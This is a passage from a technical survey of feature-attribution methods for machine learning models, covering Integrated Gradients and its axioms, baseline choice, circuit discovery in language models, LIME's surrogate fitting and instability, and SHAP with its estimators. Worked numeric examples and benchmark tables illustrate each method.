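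Both steps turned out to have gaps. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, point out that Friedman's theorem assumes a cost that never falls as demand grows, and shares that are never negative. A network's score can fall, so the theorem doesn't apply, and methods whose paths turn back also satisfy the four axioms. For example, with the score x₁·x₂, the baseline (0, 0) and the input (1, 1), a path can go once around the unit square, raising x₁, raising x₂, lowering x₁ and lowering x₂, before raising x₁ and then x₂ again. This path gives attributions of −1 for x₁ and +2 for x₂. They add up to 1, as completeness requires, but the −1 makes no sense because raising x₁ never lowers the score anywhere in the square. Lundstrom and colleagues repair the claim by adding an axiom, non-decreasing positivity, which says that no attribution may be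 negative if moving features from the baseline towards the input never lowers the score. The only methods that satisfy all the axioms are then path methods in the original sense and averages of them.

Miguel Lerma and Mirtha Lucas found the second gap: the symmetry axiom applies only when two features have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline. A path can therefore be straight in those cases and curved in all others. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) closes this gap by requiring attributions to stay the same when a feature changes units, such as from Fahrenheit to Celsius. With that addition, Integrated Gradients is the only symmetric method that uses a single path without turning back.

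Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also characterize Integrated Gradients by how it handles products of inputs. If the score is x₁²·x₂ and the baseline is zero, the input (2, 2) gives a score of 8. Integrated Gradients splits it in proportion to the exponents, with 5.33 for x₁ and 2.67 for x₂, while Shapley values give 4 to each. Neither split is obviously wrong, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn doubt that there is a single best attribution method.

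The axioms don't guarantee stable attributions either. With the score max(x₁, x₂) and a zero baseline, the input (1, 0.99) gives attributions of 1 and 0, and the nearly identical input (0.99, 1) gives 0 and 1. At (1, 1) the attributions are undefined because the gradient doesn't exist anywhere on the path.

### Choosing a baseline

The axioms don't specify a baseline, so two people can follow all of them and still get different attributions. The factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ gives zero attribution to any feature that equals its baseline value, however steep the gradient. A black baseline therefore gives black pixels no attribution, and a baseline of any other single colour does the same to pixels of that colour. Sturmfels and colleagues give the example of a model that has learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. If a patient has a level of 0, which would be fatal, an all-zero baseline, which is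 Captum's default, gives blood sugar an attribution of 0.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with a score near zero and no signal of its own. A picture of a microscope could be altered imperceptibly so that its score for "elephant" is zero, but if it were used as the baseline, the attributions for an elephant photograph would partly reflect the microscope. They suggest a black image for vision. For text they use all-zero word vectors, which don't correspond to any real sentence. They argue that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, so a zero vector is a natural way to represent a word with no importance.

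Sturmfels and colleagues consider several alternative baselines for images. The valid image farthest from the input never matches its colours, but it contains a lot of information about the input, so it hardly represents a missing input. A blurred copy looks like missing information to a person, but it gives little attribution to pixels that resemble their neighbours because blurring barely changes them. Random noise avoids both problems, but some noise pixels will match the input by chance.

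Averaging over many baselines removes such accidents. Expected Gradients, a method by Erion and colleagues, draws the baselines from the training data:

EGᵢ(x) = average of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ

Each term of the average uses a random training example as x′ and a random α between 0 and 1. The attributions add up to the input's score minus the baselines' average score, so they explain how the input differs from ordinary data. Sturmfels and colleagues observe that the sum converges more slowly than with a single baseline. *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023) criticizes the method for often overestimating the importance of irrelevant background.

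Background can matter to a model, though. Sturmfels and colleagues altered a dataset of handwritten digits so that the brightness of the top left corner encoded the digit, and trained a network on it to over 99% accuracy. Expected Gradients highlighted the corner. A simple edge detector, which doesn't use the network, highlighted the digit and looked more sensible. Removing the corner patch confirmed that the network relied heavily on it.

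They also compared baselines on 1,000 photographs by removing the pixels with the highest attributions and measuring how far the score fell. Training examples and uniform noise did better than most alternatives. The blurred baseline did equally well when the test removed pixels by blurring them, which suggests that such a test favours baselines that resemble its way of removing pixels. When they instead removed a box around the centre of mass of each map, every baseline did only slightly better than random attributions, possibly because the main object tends to be in the middle of the photograph. They don't name a best baseline, and these tests couldn't identify one. In practice it makes sense to choose a baseline that fits the question, state it, and check whether the conclusion holds with a second one.

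### Other paths

Integrated Gradients often scatters attributions over pixels that seem unrelated to the object. Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021), in *Guided Integrated Gradients*, trace part of this noise to the straight path. The half-faded images along it can have steep gradients for irrelevant pixels, and these gradients tend to point in similar directions from one step to the next, so they don't cancel out.

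Guided Integrated Gradients builds its path step by step. At each step it takes the pixels that haven't reached their final value, picks the 10% with the smallest gradients and moves only those towards the input. Completeness still holds, but linearity is no longer guaranteed because each model has its own path. The steps for one image also have to run one after another. The path can stray far from the straight line, so users can make the two meet at a number of fixed points.

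Kapishnikov and colleagues measured how well attributions matched areas people had marked. In the table, a score of 0.5 is chance level and 1 is a perfect match. All path methods use a black baseline.

| Method | ImageNet (Inception network) | Open Images | Retinal images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge detector | 0.610 | 0.606 | 0.643 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.655 | 0.557 | 0.833 |
| Guided, no fixed points | 0.712 | 0.630 | 0.619 |
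| Guided, 20 fixed points | 0.696 | 0.624 | 0.863 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.761 | 0.474 | 0.837 |

The guided version with 20 fixed points beats the original method on all three datasets. Without fixed points, the guided version fails badly on the retinal dataset, which has only 165 images. On Open Images, a collection of everyday photographs, the original method does worse than the edge detector.

An attribution map can match what people would highlight without showing what the network relied on, so the researchers also showed the network only the highlighted regions and measured how well its score recovered. On ImageNet, Integrated Gradients scored 0.499, the guided version 0.546 and Grad-CAM 0.739. On Open Images, Grad-CAM came last with 0.662, behind Integrated Gradients at 0.694 and the guided version at 0.701. A method that scores every pixel therefore doesn't always find the right region better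 than Grad-CAM's coarse grid does.

The choice of baseline affected these results too. Replacing the black baseline with two random ones raised the original method's match with the marked areas from 0.655 to 0.689 on ImageNet but lowered it from 0.833 to 0.791 on the retinal images.

### Connections inside language models

Researchers now also use integrated gradients to look for circuits inside language models. A circuit is a small set of components and connections that is enough for the model to do a task. GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, has 32,491 connections if the components are its attention heads and feed-forward blocks (MLPs). The direct way to test a connection is activation patching. The researcher runs the model on "The keys on the cabinet", replaces the signal on one connection with the signal from "The key on the cabinet", and records how the probability of "are" relative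 to "is" changes. Testing every connection this way takes tens of thousands of runs.

Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all of these effects at once by multiplying the change in each signal by a gradient. However, the gradient can still be zero where the model's output has flattened out. EAP-IG, introduced in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024), addresses this by averaging the gradient over five blends of the two sentences' word vectors, with the altered sentence as the baseline.

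To test a circuit, they kept the signals on its connections, replaced all the others with signals from the altered sentence, and measured how much of the model's performance survived. On subject–verb agreement, EAP's circuits failed completely until they contained 1,000 connections, while EAP-IG avoided this failure. When the model had to name the country of a capital, EAP-IG recovered at least 20 percentage points more of the performance than EAP at every circuit size. In another task, the model reads that Mary and John went shopping and that John handed over some milk, and it must name Mary as the recipient. Both methods levelled off at about 60% on this task, while circuits based on real patching quickly passed 80%.

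*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) uses EAP-IG to follow circuits through training and across model sizes, and *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) uses it to choose which parts of a model to edit when changing a fact.

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), compared such methods on four tasks and four language models. Its main measure is how far a circuit's behaviour is from the full model's, averaged over circuits of many sizes. Zero is best, and random circuits score about 0.7. On the Mary and John task with the small model Qwen-2.5, EAP scored 0.15 and EAP-IG scored 0.02. Actually patching every connection scored 0.49, perhaps because it takes so much computation that the researchers had to use fewer examples. It also tests connections one at a time, which may not predict the effect of removing many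 together.

Mueller and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG is the best method on average, but its advantage disappears on the largest model they tested, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. There, EAP-IG scored 0.14 on simple multiple-choice questions and 0.22 on hard science questions, against 0.09 and 0.18 for plain EAP. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that in a later competition on the same benchmark, combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects worked particularly well.

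These methods share the name of Integrated Gradients but not all of its guarantees. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three versions for a model's internal parts. Conductance follows the original path exactly, multiplying each small change in a neuron by the gradient at that point and adding up the results. EAP-IG averages the gradient, then multiplies it by the neuron's total change. A third version treats the neuron as the input and moves its value in a straight line.

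The difference can be large. Suppose a neuron computes h = x², the score is h², and x goes from 0 to 1. The score rises by 1, and conductance credits the neuron with all of that rise. The shortcut in EAP-IG credits it with only 2/3, because the neuron changes slowly at first and quickly later, when the gradient is higher.

Conductance can also link neurons to one region of an image. Lundstrom and colleagues used a photograph of two traffic lights and ranked the neurons in one layer by how much they contributed to the attributions around one light. After they switched off the top 1%, the attributions moved to the other light, and the network's confidence rose from 0.981 to 0.996.

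Arora and colleagues note that conductance is missing from recent benchmarks, so its performance in language models remains unclear. They prefer RelP, a newer method that replaces the model's non-linear steps with linear ones that match them on the current input. RelP needs one backward pass, while their version of integrated gradients, the third one, needs ten. On subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1, RelP did better in almost all settings, and about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's behaviour almost perfectly. On the Llama tasks of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, where lower scores are better, RelP averaged 0.08, compared with 0.10 for EAP-IG and 0.08 for plain EAP.

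## LIME: the weights of a simple model fitted around one prediction

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) alters copies of an input, scores them with the complex model, and fits a simple model, called a surrogate, to those scores. The surrogate only has to approximate the complex model near the original input, and its weights are the attributions.

### From an input to a list of weights

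Ribeiro and colleagues first describe the input with on/off features, such as words or superpixels. In a table, each numeric column becomes a range such as "age over 50", and the feature is on when the value falls in that range. All features are on for the original input. The algorithm then has four steps:

1. Switch off random features, thousands of times over, and turn each result back into an ordinary input, such as a sentence with some words missing.
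2. Run the model on each altered copy and record the score.
3. Weight each copy by its closeness to the original.
4. Pick at most K features and fit the surrogate to the scores.

The weight in step 3 comes from a formula called a kernel:

π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

Here D is the distance between the original x and the copy z, and σ is the kernel width. With a small width, only copies close to the original have much influence. The surrogate g is the simple model that minimizes

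Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g)

where the sum runs over all copies, f(z) is the model's score for a copy, z′ is the copy's list of on/off features, and Ω is a penalty for complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues use a weighted sum for g and set Ω to infinity if more than K weights differ from zero.

Trying every set of K features would take too long, so LIME uses a shortcut called K-LASSO. The lasso is a form of regression that penalizes the sum of the absolute values of the weights. When the penalty is large enough, every weight is zero, and as it shrinks, features enter the model one by one. K-LASSO keeps the first K features and fits their weights again without the penalty.

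The LIME library's documentation describes different defaults. For K up to 6, the software adds features one at a time. For larger K, it fits all features and keeps those with the largest weights. The final fit is a ridge regression, which slightly shrinks the weights towards zero. The software takes 5,000 samples for a text or a table row and 1,000 for an image. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues needed under three seconds on a laptop to explain a prediction of a random forest with 1,000 trees, and about ten minutes to explain a prediction of the Inception image network.

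### A worked example: "not bad"

Suppose a model gives the phrase "not bad" a positive score of 0.9, "not" alone 0.4, "bad" alone 0.1 and an empty text 0.5. The table shows these scores and the predictions of two surrogates. The first surrogate weights all four copies equally, and the second halves a copy's weight for each missing word.

| Words kept | Model | Surrogate, equal weights | Surrogate, halved weights |
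|---|---|---|---|
| not bad | 0.9 | 0.675 | 0.8 |
| not | 0.4 | 0.625 | 0.6 |
| bad | 0.1 | 0.325 | 0.3 |
| (none) | 0.5 | 0.275 | 0.1 |

With equal weights, the fit gives 0.35 for "not", 0.05 for "bad" and an intercept of 0.275. These add up to 0.675, but the model's score is 0.9 because the two words interact. Adding "not" to an empty text lowers the score by 0.1, while adding it to "bad" raises the score by 0.8. A weighted sum can give "not" only one effect, so the fit uses the average, 0.35. The two effects differ by 0.9, which the fit spreads evenly over the four copies, leaving an error of 0.225 in each.

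Halving a sample's weight for each deleted word gives fitted weights of 0.5 for "not" and 0.2 for "bad", with an intercept of 0.1. As the kernel narrows further, and without a ridge penalty, the fitted weights approach 0.8 and 0.5, which are the drops in the score from deleting each word alone from the full phrase. The weight of "bad" can therefore be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.5 for the same model and phrase, depending on the kernel width, which few readers of the explanation will see.

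A more flexible surrogate avoids the compromise. A decision tree with four leaves would reproduce all four scores exactly, but it wouldn't give each word a single weight. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) replaces the weighted sum with trees built from neural networks.

### What the software returns

The library's fitting function returns an intercept, a list of features with their weights, a goodness of fit (R²) and the surrogate's prediction for the original input. For "not bad" with equal weights and no ridge penalty, the intercept would be 0.275, the list would contain ("not", 0.35) and ("bad", 0.05), R² would be 0.38 and the prediction would be 0.675. The weights and the intercept add up to the surrogate's prediction, not the model's. Kernel SHAP uses a very similar regression but sets it up so that the contributions add up to the model's score.

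For an image, the output contains an array that assigns each pixel to a patch, and one weight per patch. By default, the plotting function shows only five patches, all with positive weights, so the picture leaves out evidence against the class. For text, all occurrences of a word share one weight unless the user asks for a separate weight for each position.

R² measures the fit over all the samples, so it can be high even if the surrogate fits poorly close to the input. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, fitted logistic surrogates around 50 points on the decision boundary of a small neural network with two inputs. Their mean squared error was 0.054 over the whole neighbourhood but 0.109 close to the point. Only 4.3% of the test samples fell that close, so they hardly affected the overall figure.

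### Why a weight on a binned column is not a slope

By default, the library splits each numeric column into four bins at its quartiles. To create an altered row, it picks a random bin for each column and draws a value from that bin. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) calculates the values that the weights approach as the number of samples grows. With a wide kernel, the weight on "age over 50" is the average score of the sampled rows in that bin minus the average score of the other rows. The weight therefore measures how people over 50 differ from everyone else, not how one more year of age would change the score.

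Suppose a risk score rises by 0.01 with every year of age, and the average ages in the four bins are 25, 35, 45 and 60. For a person in the oldest bin, the weight is 0.01 · (60 − 35) = 0.25, because the other three averages have a mean of 35. For someone in the third bin it is 0.05, and for someone in the youngest bin it is −0.22, even though the slope is 0.01 for all of them.

Binning has other odd effects. A 51-year-old and an 80-year-old get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise, if their ages and all their other columns fall in the same bins. The number of bins can also determine whether a feature gets any weight. If a column's values are spread evenly between −10 and 10 and the input lies in the middle one of five bins, the average inside the bin and the average outside it are both zero. If the model being explained is linear, the column's weight is then zero however strongly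 the score depends on it. With four bins, there is no middle bin, so the weight is no longer zero. Users can switch binning off, which makes the weights of numeric columns slopes of the surrogate.

The analysis also shows that for a linear model, each weight is proportional to the model's coefficient, with a factor that depends on the bins, and that columns a model doesn't use get a weight of zero, apart from noise. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) likewise finds that the weights are meaningful for linear models and simple decision trees. For images, *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) shows that if the model is smooth, a patch's weight resembles the sum of the integrated gradients over its pixels, even though LIME has no access to gradients.

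### Tests with people

The newsgroup classifier from the introduction reached 94% accuracy on held-out posts, partly by using words such as "Posting", but only 57.3% on 1,638 web pages about atheism and Christianity. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a second version after removing many of the suspicious words. It scored 88.6% on the held-out posts and 69.0% on the web pages, so anyone choosing by held-out accuracy would have picked the worse classifier. Most crowd workers who compared LIME explanations of the two picked the better one.

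In another experiment, crowd workers without training in machine learning read explanations of the worse classifier and marked words that seemed irrelevant. In three rounds totaling about 11 minutes, they removed around 200 words and clearly improved the classifier's accuracy on the web pages.

SP-LIME (submodular pick) is a procedure for choosing which predictions to show people. It explains many inputs and computes each feature's overall importance as the square root of the sum of its absolute weights. Then it repeatedly selects the input whose explanation adds the most importance from features not yet covered. If the first explanation contains "dull" and "plot", a second containing only "dull" adds nothing, so an input whose explanation contains "actor" would be chosen over it. The selection covers at least 63% of the importance that the best selection of the same size would cover. Workers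 picked the better classifier more often when shown SP-LIME's selection than when shown random posts. The method can't be applied directly to images, because a patch in one photograph doesn't correspond to a patch in another.

LIME's best-known experiment used a deliberately bad classifier, trained on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom. Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a machine learning course first saw ten of its predictions without explanations. Two of the predictions were wrong, one for a husky in snow and one for a wolf without snow. At first, 10 of the students trusted the classifier, and 12 named snow as something it might be using. After they saw LIME's explanations for the same photographs, 3 trusted it and 25 named snow.

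The experiment had no comparison group that looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so a second look may account for some of the change. Snow is also an easy case for LIME because it fills large patches that a viewer recognizes at once.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME's faithfulness separately, on logistic regressions and decision trees that used at most ten words for any review. LIME found over 90% of the words these models used. Models with so few inputs are about the easiest to explain, so the result is weak evidence that LIME is faithful to neural networks.

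### Different answers on repeated runs

LIME chooses its samples at random, so two runs on the same prediction can disagree. In *S-LIME*, Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) explained one prediction of a breast cancer classifier 100 times, with 1,000 samples per run. Each run picked five of the 30 features, but only three features appeared in every run. Runs disagreed even more for a network that predicts sepsis from 600 inputs covering 24 hours of patient records. For the two patients they tested, a pair of runs agreed on the top feature only 37% and 31% of the time.

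Their remedy, S-LIME, chooses the number of samples automatically. At each step, the lasso adds the feature most correlated with whatever the surrogate doesn't yet explain. S-LIME tests whether the best candidate's lead over the runner-up could be due to chance. If it could, S-LIME estimates how many samples it needs to tell the two apart and starts again with that number, up to a limit. With a limit of 100,000 samples, all runs agreed on the top feature for both patients. Zhou and colleagues still warn that a weighted sum of a few features may describe such a network badly, however many samples are used.

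*GLIME* (2023) proves how many samples are enough for LIME's weights to converge. That number grows at least 16-fold with each added feature, and exponentially as the kernel narrows. The bound covers the worst case, so LIME may need far fewer samples in practice, but this growth is consistent with the poor results with 600 inputs.

LIME's explanations can be stable and still be wrong. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, generated data with eight features. A decision tree uses three of them to split the inputs into six regions, and each region has its own set of three features that determine the label. LIME tended to pick the features that determine the region, even where others determined the label. When they drew the samples ten times closer to the input in one such region, LIME picked the right three features.

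### The kernel width

The kernel should keep the surrogate local, but the default kernel for tables does little to achieve this. For d columns, the default width is σ = 0.75 · √d, and the software gives a row that differs from the original in k bins a weight of exp(−k/(2σ²)). With ten columns, a row that differs in all ten still has a weight of 0.41, compared with 1 for a row that differs in none.

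This kernel counts the columns that fall in a different bin and ignores how far apart the values are. In an example by Garreau and von Luxburg, a tree's score had a single bump and was flat everywhere else. LIME gave the first column a large weight even for inputs far from the bump, because their values in that column fell in the same bin as the bump. Garreau and von Luxburg expect this to be less visible in data with many columns.

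Changing the kernel width can also reverse a feature's apparent effect on the prediction. For a non-linear model trained on wine data, the weights shrank to zero at very small widths and levelled off at large ones, and at least one changed sign in between. Garreau and von Luxburg recommend a wide kernel for this reason, but a very wide kernel counts every sample almost equally, so the explanation is hardly local any more.

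Their earlier analysis, *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), found that the width had a more drastic effect in a simplified version of LIME. For the model 10·x₁ − 10·x₂, a width of 1 gave weights of about 11.4 and −4.1, although both features matter equally. At a width of 0.53, the second weight disappeared. The later analysis shows that the width has no effect on the weights of a linear model in the default software, so the simplification caused this failure. But the sign changes on the wine data occurred with the software's own kernel. Zhou and colleagues mention OptiLIME, which looks for a width that balances stability against the quality of the fit. A simpler precaution is to run LIME at several widths and distrust any weight whose sign changes with the width.

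### How to cut up an image

Common superpixel algorithms such as Quickshift and SLIC group neighbouring pixels by colour and ignore layout, so superpixels suit photographs better than scanned pages. In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) used different kinds of patches to explain a classifier's predictions for invoices, budgets and forms. Agreement between repeated runs is the average rank correlation between their weights.

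| Patches | Agreement between runs | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Quickshift superpixels | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| SLIC superpixels | 0.79 | 0.22 |
| Boxes around text | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 0.98 | 0.51 |
| Text boxes and a 30 × 10 grid | 0.62 | 0.29 |

Part of the improvement comes from using fewer patches, since the finest grid did worse than SLIC. A 4 × 4 grid gives stable weights but can't show which line of an invoice mattered. Even the best R² in the study, 0.57, leaves much of the model's behaviour unexplained.

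The text boxes also revealed a shortcut. Many documents in this dataset carry an identification code that indicates their class, and earlier studies had found that classifiers rely on it. The explanation with text boxes ranked the code first in 15 of 60 documents. With SLIC superpixels, the code was among the top five patches in only 5 of those 15, and its average rank in the other 10 was about 39. This comparison favors the text boxes, because Telnoff and colleagues chose the 15 documents where text boxes had succeeded. Still, SLIC may rank a small code low because a superpixel merges it with the blank paper around it.

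### Unnatural inputs

Like other methods that fill in missing features, LIME can create unrealistic inputs. *Regional Explanations* (2026) lists the usual sampling, which ignores dependence between features, as one of LIME's main limitations.

For images, one remedy is to fill the hidden patches with realistic content. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) tests LILI, a version of LIME that does this, with ten runs on each of 100 images. The realistic content did not make the explanations more stable across runs. Standard LIME scored 0.889 and LILI 0.852, where 1 means that all runs rank the top ten patches identically.

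For tabular data, Burger compared LIME's own sampling (with binning switched off) to resampling complete rows from the 150 real records nearest to the input. The test covered 250 predictions by a random forest trained on census data. A detector of unusual rows flagged 35.9% of LIME's samples, 4.2% of the resampled rows and 10.1% of real rows it hadn't seen. Switching between the two sampling methods changed the most important feature in 90% of cases, while repeating the resampling changed it in 8%. On real records near the input, the surrogate's squared error was 0.017 with LIME's samples and 0.006 with the resampled rows.

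LIME fills in each column separately, which breaks the links between columns. Its samples also spread much further from the input than nearby records do, and that may matter more. In another test, Burger shuffled all the columns of the nearby records independently, which also breaks the links, but the detector flagged only 4.8% of the rows and the error stayed below 0.007. Drawing nearby real records solves both problems, but it requires a dataset with enough records close to the input.

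## SHAP: contributions that add up to the prediction

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) gives each feature a contribution to the prediction. Unlike LIME's weights, these contributions add up to the difference between the prediction and an average prediction. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) bases the method on Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 as a way to share what a group of players earns together. SHAP treats the features as the players and the prediction as the earnings.

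Suppose a model has two features, A and B. Its average score is 10 with neither feature, 14 with A alone, 12 with B alone and 22 with both. If A comes first, it adds 4 and B then adds 8. If B comes first, it adds 2 and A then adds 10. A feature's Shapley value is its average contribution over the two orders, so A gets (4 + 10)/2 = 7 and B gets (8 + 2)/2 = 5. These values add up to 12, the difference between 22 and 10.

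### The formula and its three properties

With M features, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! · (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] · (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S))

S runs over all sets of features that exclude i, |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the score when only the features in S are present. The difference at the end is the change in score when feature i is added to S. The fraction in front is the share of all feature orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i. With three features in total, this fraction is 1/3 when S is empty, 1/6 when S contains one feature, and 1/3 when S contains two.

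Lundberg and Lee ask attributions to have three properties:

- Local accuracy: the attributions and the average score add up to the model's score.
- Missingness: a feature that is absent from the input, such as a word that isn't in the text, gets zero.
- Consistency: if the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before to every set of other features, its attribution doesn't fall.

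Shapley values are the only additive attributions with all three properties. The proof uses a theorem that H. Peyton Young published in 1985.

The theorem takes the scores v(S) as given, but a model that can't run without B has no direct score for "A alone". There are several ways to define one, and each gives its own Shapley values with the same three properties. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) therefore argues that the uniqueness result loses its meaning for model explanation. This criticism seems right about the claim that mathematics singles out one explanation, but the theorem does determine how to divide the credit once the user has chosen v.

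The division also seems to match people's sense of fairness. Lundberg and Lee described to online workers a sickness score that was 5 with either fever or cough alone, 2 with both and 0 with neither, and asked them to explain a score of 2. SHAP assigns 1 to each symptom. In a second story, three men answered 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly and together won 5 dollars, one for each correct answer by the highest scorer. SHAP gives them 3, 2 and 0 dollars. In both cases, the workers' answers agreed much better with SHAP than with the competing methods. But the workers could see the whole rule, so the experiment doesn't show that SHAP helps people understand a model whose rule they can't see.

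Averaging over orders also avoids the instability of Integrated Gradients on the score max(x₁, x₂). With a zero baseline and the input (1, 0.99), the Shapley values are 0.505 and 0.495, while Integrated Gradients gives 1 and 0.

### The raw output and its units

According to the SHAP library's documentation, the output for a model with one score includes an array of attributions with one row per explained input and one column per feature. If the model has several scores, such as one per class, the array has a third dimension. The output also includes the base values, which are the average scores on the background data, and usually a copy of the explained inputs. Each row's attributions and its base value add up to the model's score for that input, apart from any approximation error.

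SHAP's *Migrating to the new “Explanation” API* shows the output for two people from a census dataset, with 12 features each. The model, built with XGBoost, adds up the outputs of many decision trees. The base value of −2.70 is in log-odds (another name for the logit of a model with two classes) rather than a probability. The first person's 12 attributions add up to −2.60, so the score is −5.30, which corresponds to a probability of 0.5%.

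Log-odds attributions can't be converted to probabilities one at a time. If the log-odds start at −2.7, a probability of 6.3%, an attribution of +1 raises the probability to 15.4%, and a second +1 raises it to 33.2%. The first feature seems to add 9 percentage points and the second 18, but only because of the order in which they were added. A user who wants attributions in percentage points has to compute SHAP values for the probability itself. If the two features are interchangeable, each then gets about 13 points.

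Most SHAP charts are simple summaries of the array:

- A waterfall chart shows one row. It starts at the base value, adds a bar for each feature and ends at the score.
- A beeswarm chart shows all rows. Each feature has a line of dots, one per input. A dot's horizontal position is the attribution, and its colour shows whether the feature's value is high or low.
- A bar chart of mean absolute values removes the signs and averages each column.

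In the census example, the education column has attributions of −0.46 for the first person and +0.78 for the second. A beeswarm chart would show these as two dots on opposite sides of zero. The bar chart would show only their mean absolute value, 0.62, so readers couldn't tell that education lowered one score and raised the other. A feature that matters a lot for a few people can also have a bar of the same length as one that matters a little for everyone.

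*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) cites a study in which many data scientists misunderstood what a SHAP analysis represents, yet used it to decide whether a model was ready for deployment.

### Kernel SHAP: LIME's regression with other weights

Kernel SHAP works with any model. Like LIME, it switches features on and off, records the scores and fits a weighted sum. The difference lies in how much each combination counts. If s of the M features are present, the weight is

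π(s) = (M − 1) / (C(M, s) · s · (M − s))

where C(M, s) is the number of ways to choose s features from M. For four features, the weight is 3/(4 · 1 · 3) = 0.25 with one feature present, 3/(6 · 2 · 2) = 0.125 with two and 0.25 with three. LIME gives the most weight to copies that resemble the original, but Kernel SHAP treats nearly empty and nearly full combinations alike, since both come close to isolating the effect of a single feature. For zero or four features the formula gives an infinite weight, which forces the fit to match the model exactly in these two cases. Lundberg and Lee proved that with these weights, and no penalty for complexity, the fitted weights are the Shapley values.

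In the phrase "not bad" from the LIME section, the Shapley value of "not" is the average of its two effects on the score, −0.1 and 0.8, which is 0.35. The Shapley value of "bad" is the average of −0.4 and 0.5, which is 0.05. LIME with equal weights gave the same two values, but its total fell short of the model's score of 0.9. Kernel SHAP fixes the intercept at 0.5, the score of the empty text, so the intercept and the two values add up to 0.9.

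The number of combinations doubles with each added feature and exceeds a billion at 30 features, so Kernel SHAP usually samples them. For each sampled combination, it runs the model once per row of background data, using that row to fill in the absent features. With 2,000 combinations and 100 background rows, one explanation takes 200,000 model runs.

Recent work tries to estimate Shapley values more accurately with the same number of model runs. A common trick is to sample combinations in pairs, matching each set of features with the set of all the features it leaves out. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026) explain in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* that this works because a Shapley value depends only on the difference between the two scores in each pair. In the first example, A's value is half the sum of (22 − 10) and (14 − 12), which is 7. If the scores for A alone and B alone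 both rose by 3, neither Shapley value would change.

Their method, OddSHAP, fits decision trees to the sampled scores to find the most important combinations of features, then runs a regression that models only these differences. They compared 11 estimators on eight tasks, allowing about 100 evaluations of v per feature. OddSHAP had the best average rank, 1.5, followed by RegressionMSR at 2.6. OddSHAP had the smallest error on all four tasks with 60 or more features, but on none of the four with 30 or fewer. On the largest task, with 101 features, its mean squared error was 0.13, compared with 0.75 for LeverageSHAP, an improved version of Kernel SHAP, and 2.7 for sampling random orders.

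### Tree SHAP and Deep SHAP

For decision trees, Tree SHAP computes contributions without sampling combinations of features. A tree's score depends only on the leaf that the input reaches, so the algorithm goes through the leaves and works out how each feature on the path affects the chance of reaching that leaf. Its running time grows with the product of the number of trees, the number of leaves per tree and the square of the depth. For 1,000 trees with 64 leaves each and a depth of 6, this product is about 2.3 million, however many columns the table has.

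Tree SHAP has two versions. The path-dependent version needs no background data because it uses counts stored in the tree during training. Suppose a tree splits only on whether age is over 50, and returns 0.8 for the 30% of training examples over 50 and 0.2 for the rest. Without age, the score is 0.3 · 0.8 + 0.7 · 0.2 = 0.38, so for a 60-year-old, age gets an attribution of 0.8 − 0.38 = 0.42. The other version, background SHAP, fills in the absent features from a sample of rows and is usually slower.

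Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu (2026) report in *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* that the path-dependent version is the most widely used. They note that it can give different explanations for two trees that compute the same function, because its counts depend on how each tree arranges its questions.

Wettenstein and colleagues speed up Tree SHAP by writing the Shapley value in another way. They include each feature other than A with probability p, compute how much A adds on average, and then average over all p from 0 to 1. In the first example, A adds 4 without B and 10 with B, so at probability p it adds 4 + 6p on average, which averages 7 over all p. Eight values of p were enough to reach the precision of ordinary 32-bit numbers, even for deep trees. On 12 XGBoost models, the new method was 1.06 to 10.6 times as fast as Tree SHAP on a CPU and 1.8 to 7 times as fast as the existing GPU version. The CPU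 version was added to XGBoost's code in a change intended for the release after 3.2.0, and the SHAP library calls XGBoost's code for path-dependent values.

Background SHAP has become faster too. The obvious method compares every explained row with every background row. WOODELF, the algorithm in *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (2025), groups the background rows by which of the tree's split conditions they satisfy and processes each group once. *WOODELF-HD* (2026) adapts it to deep trees.

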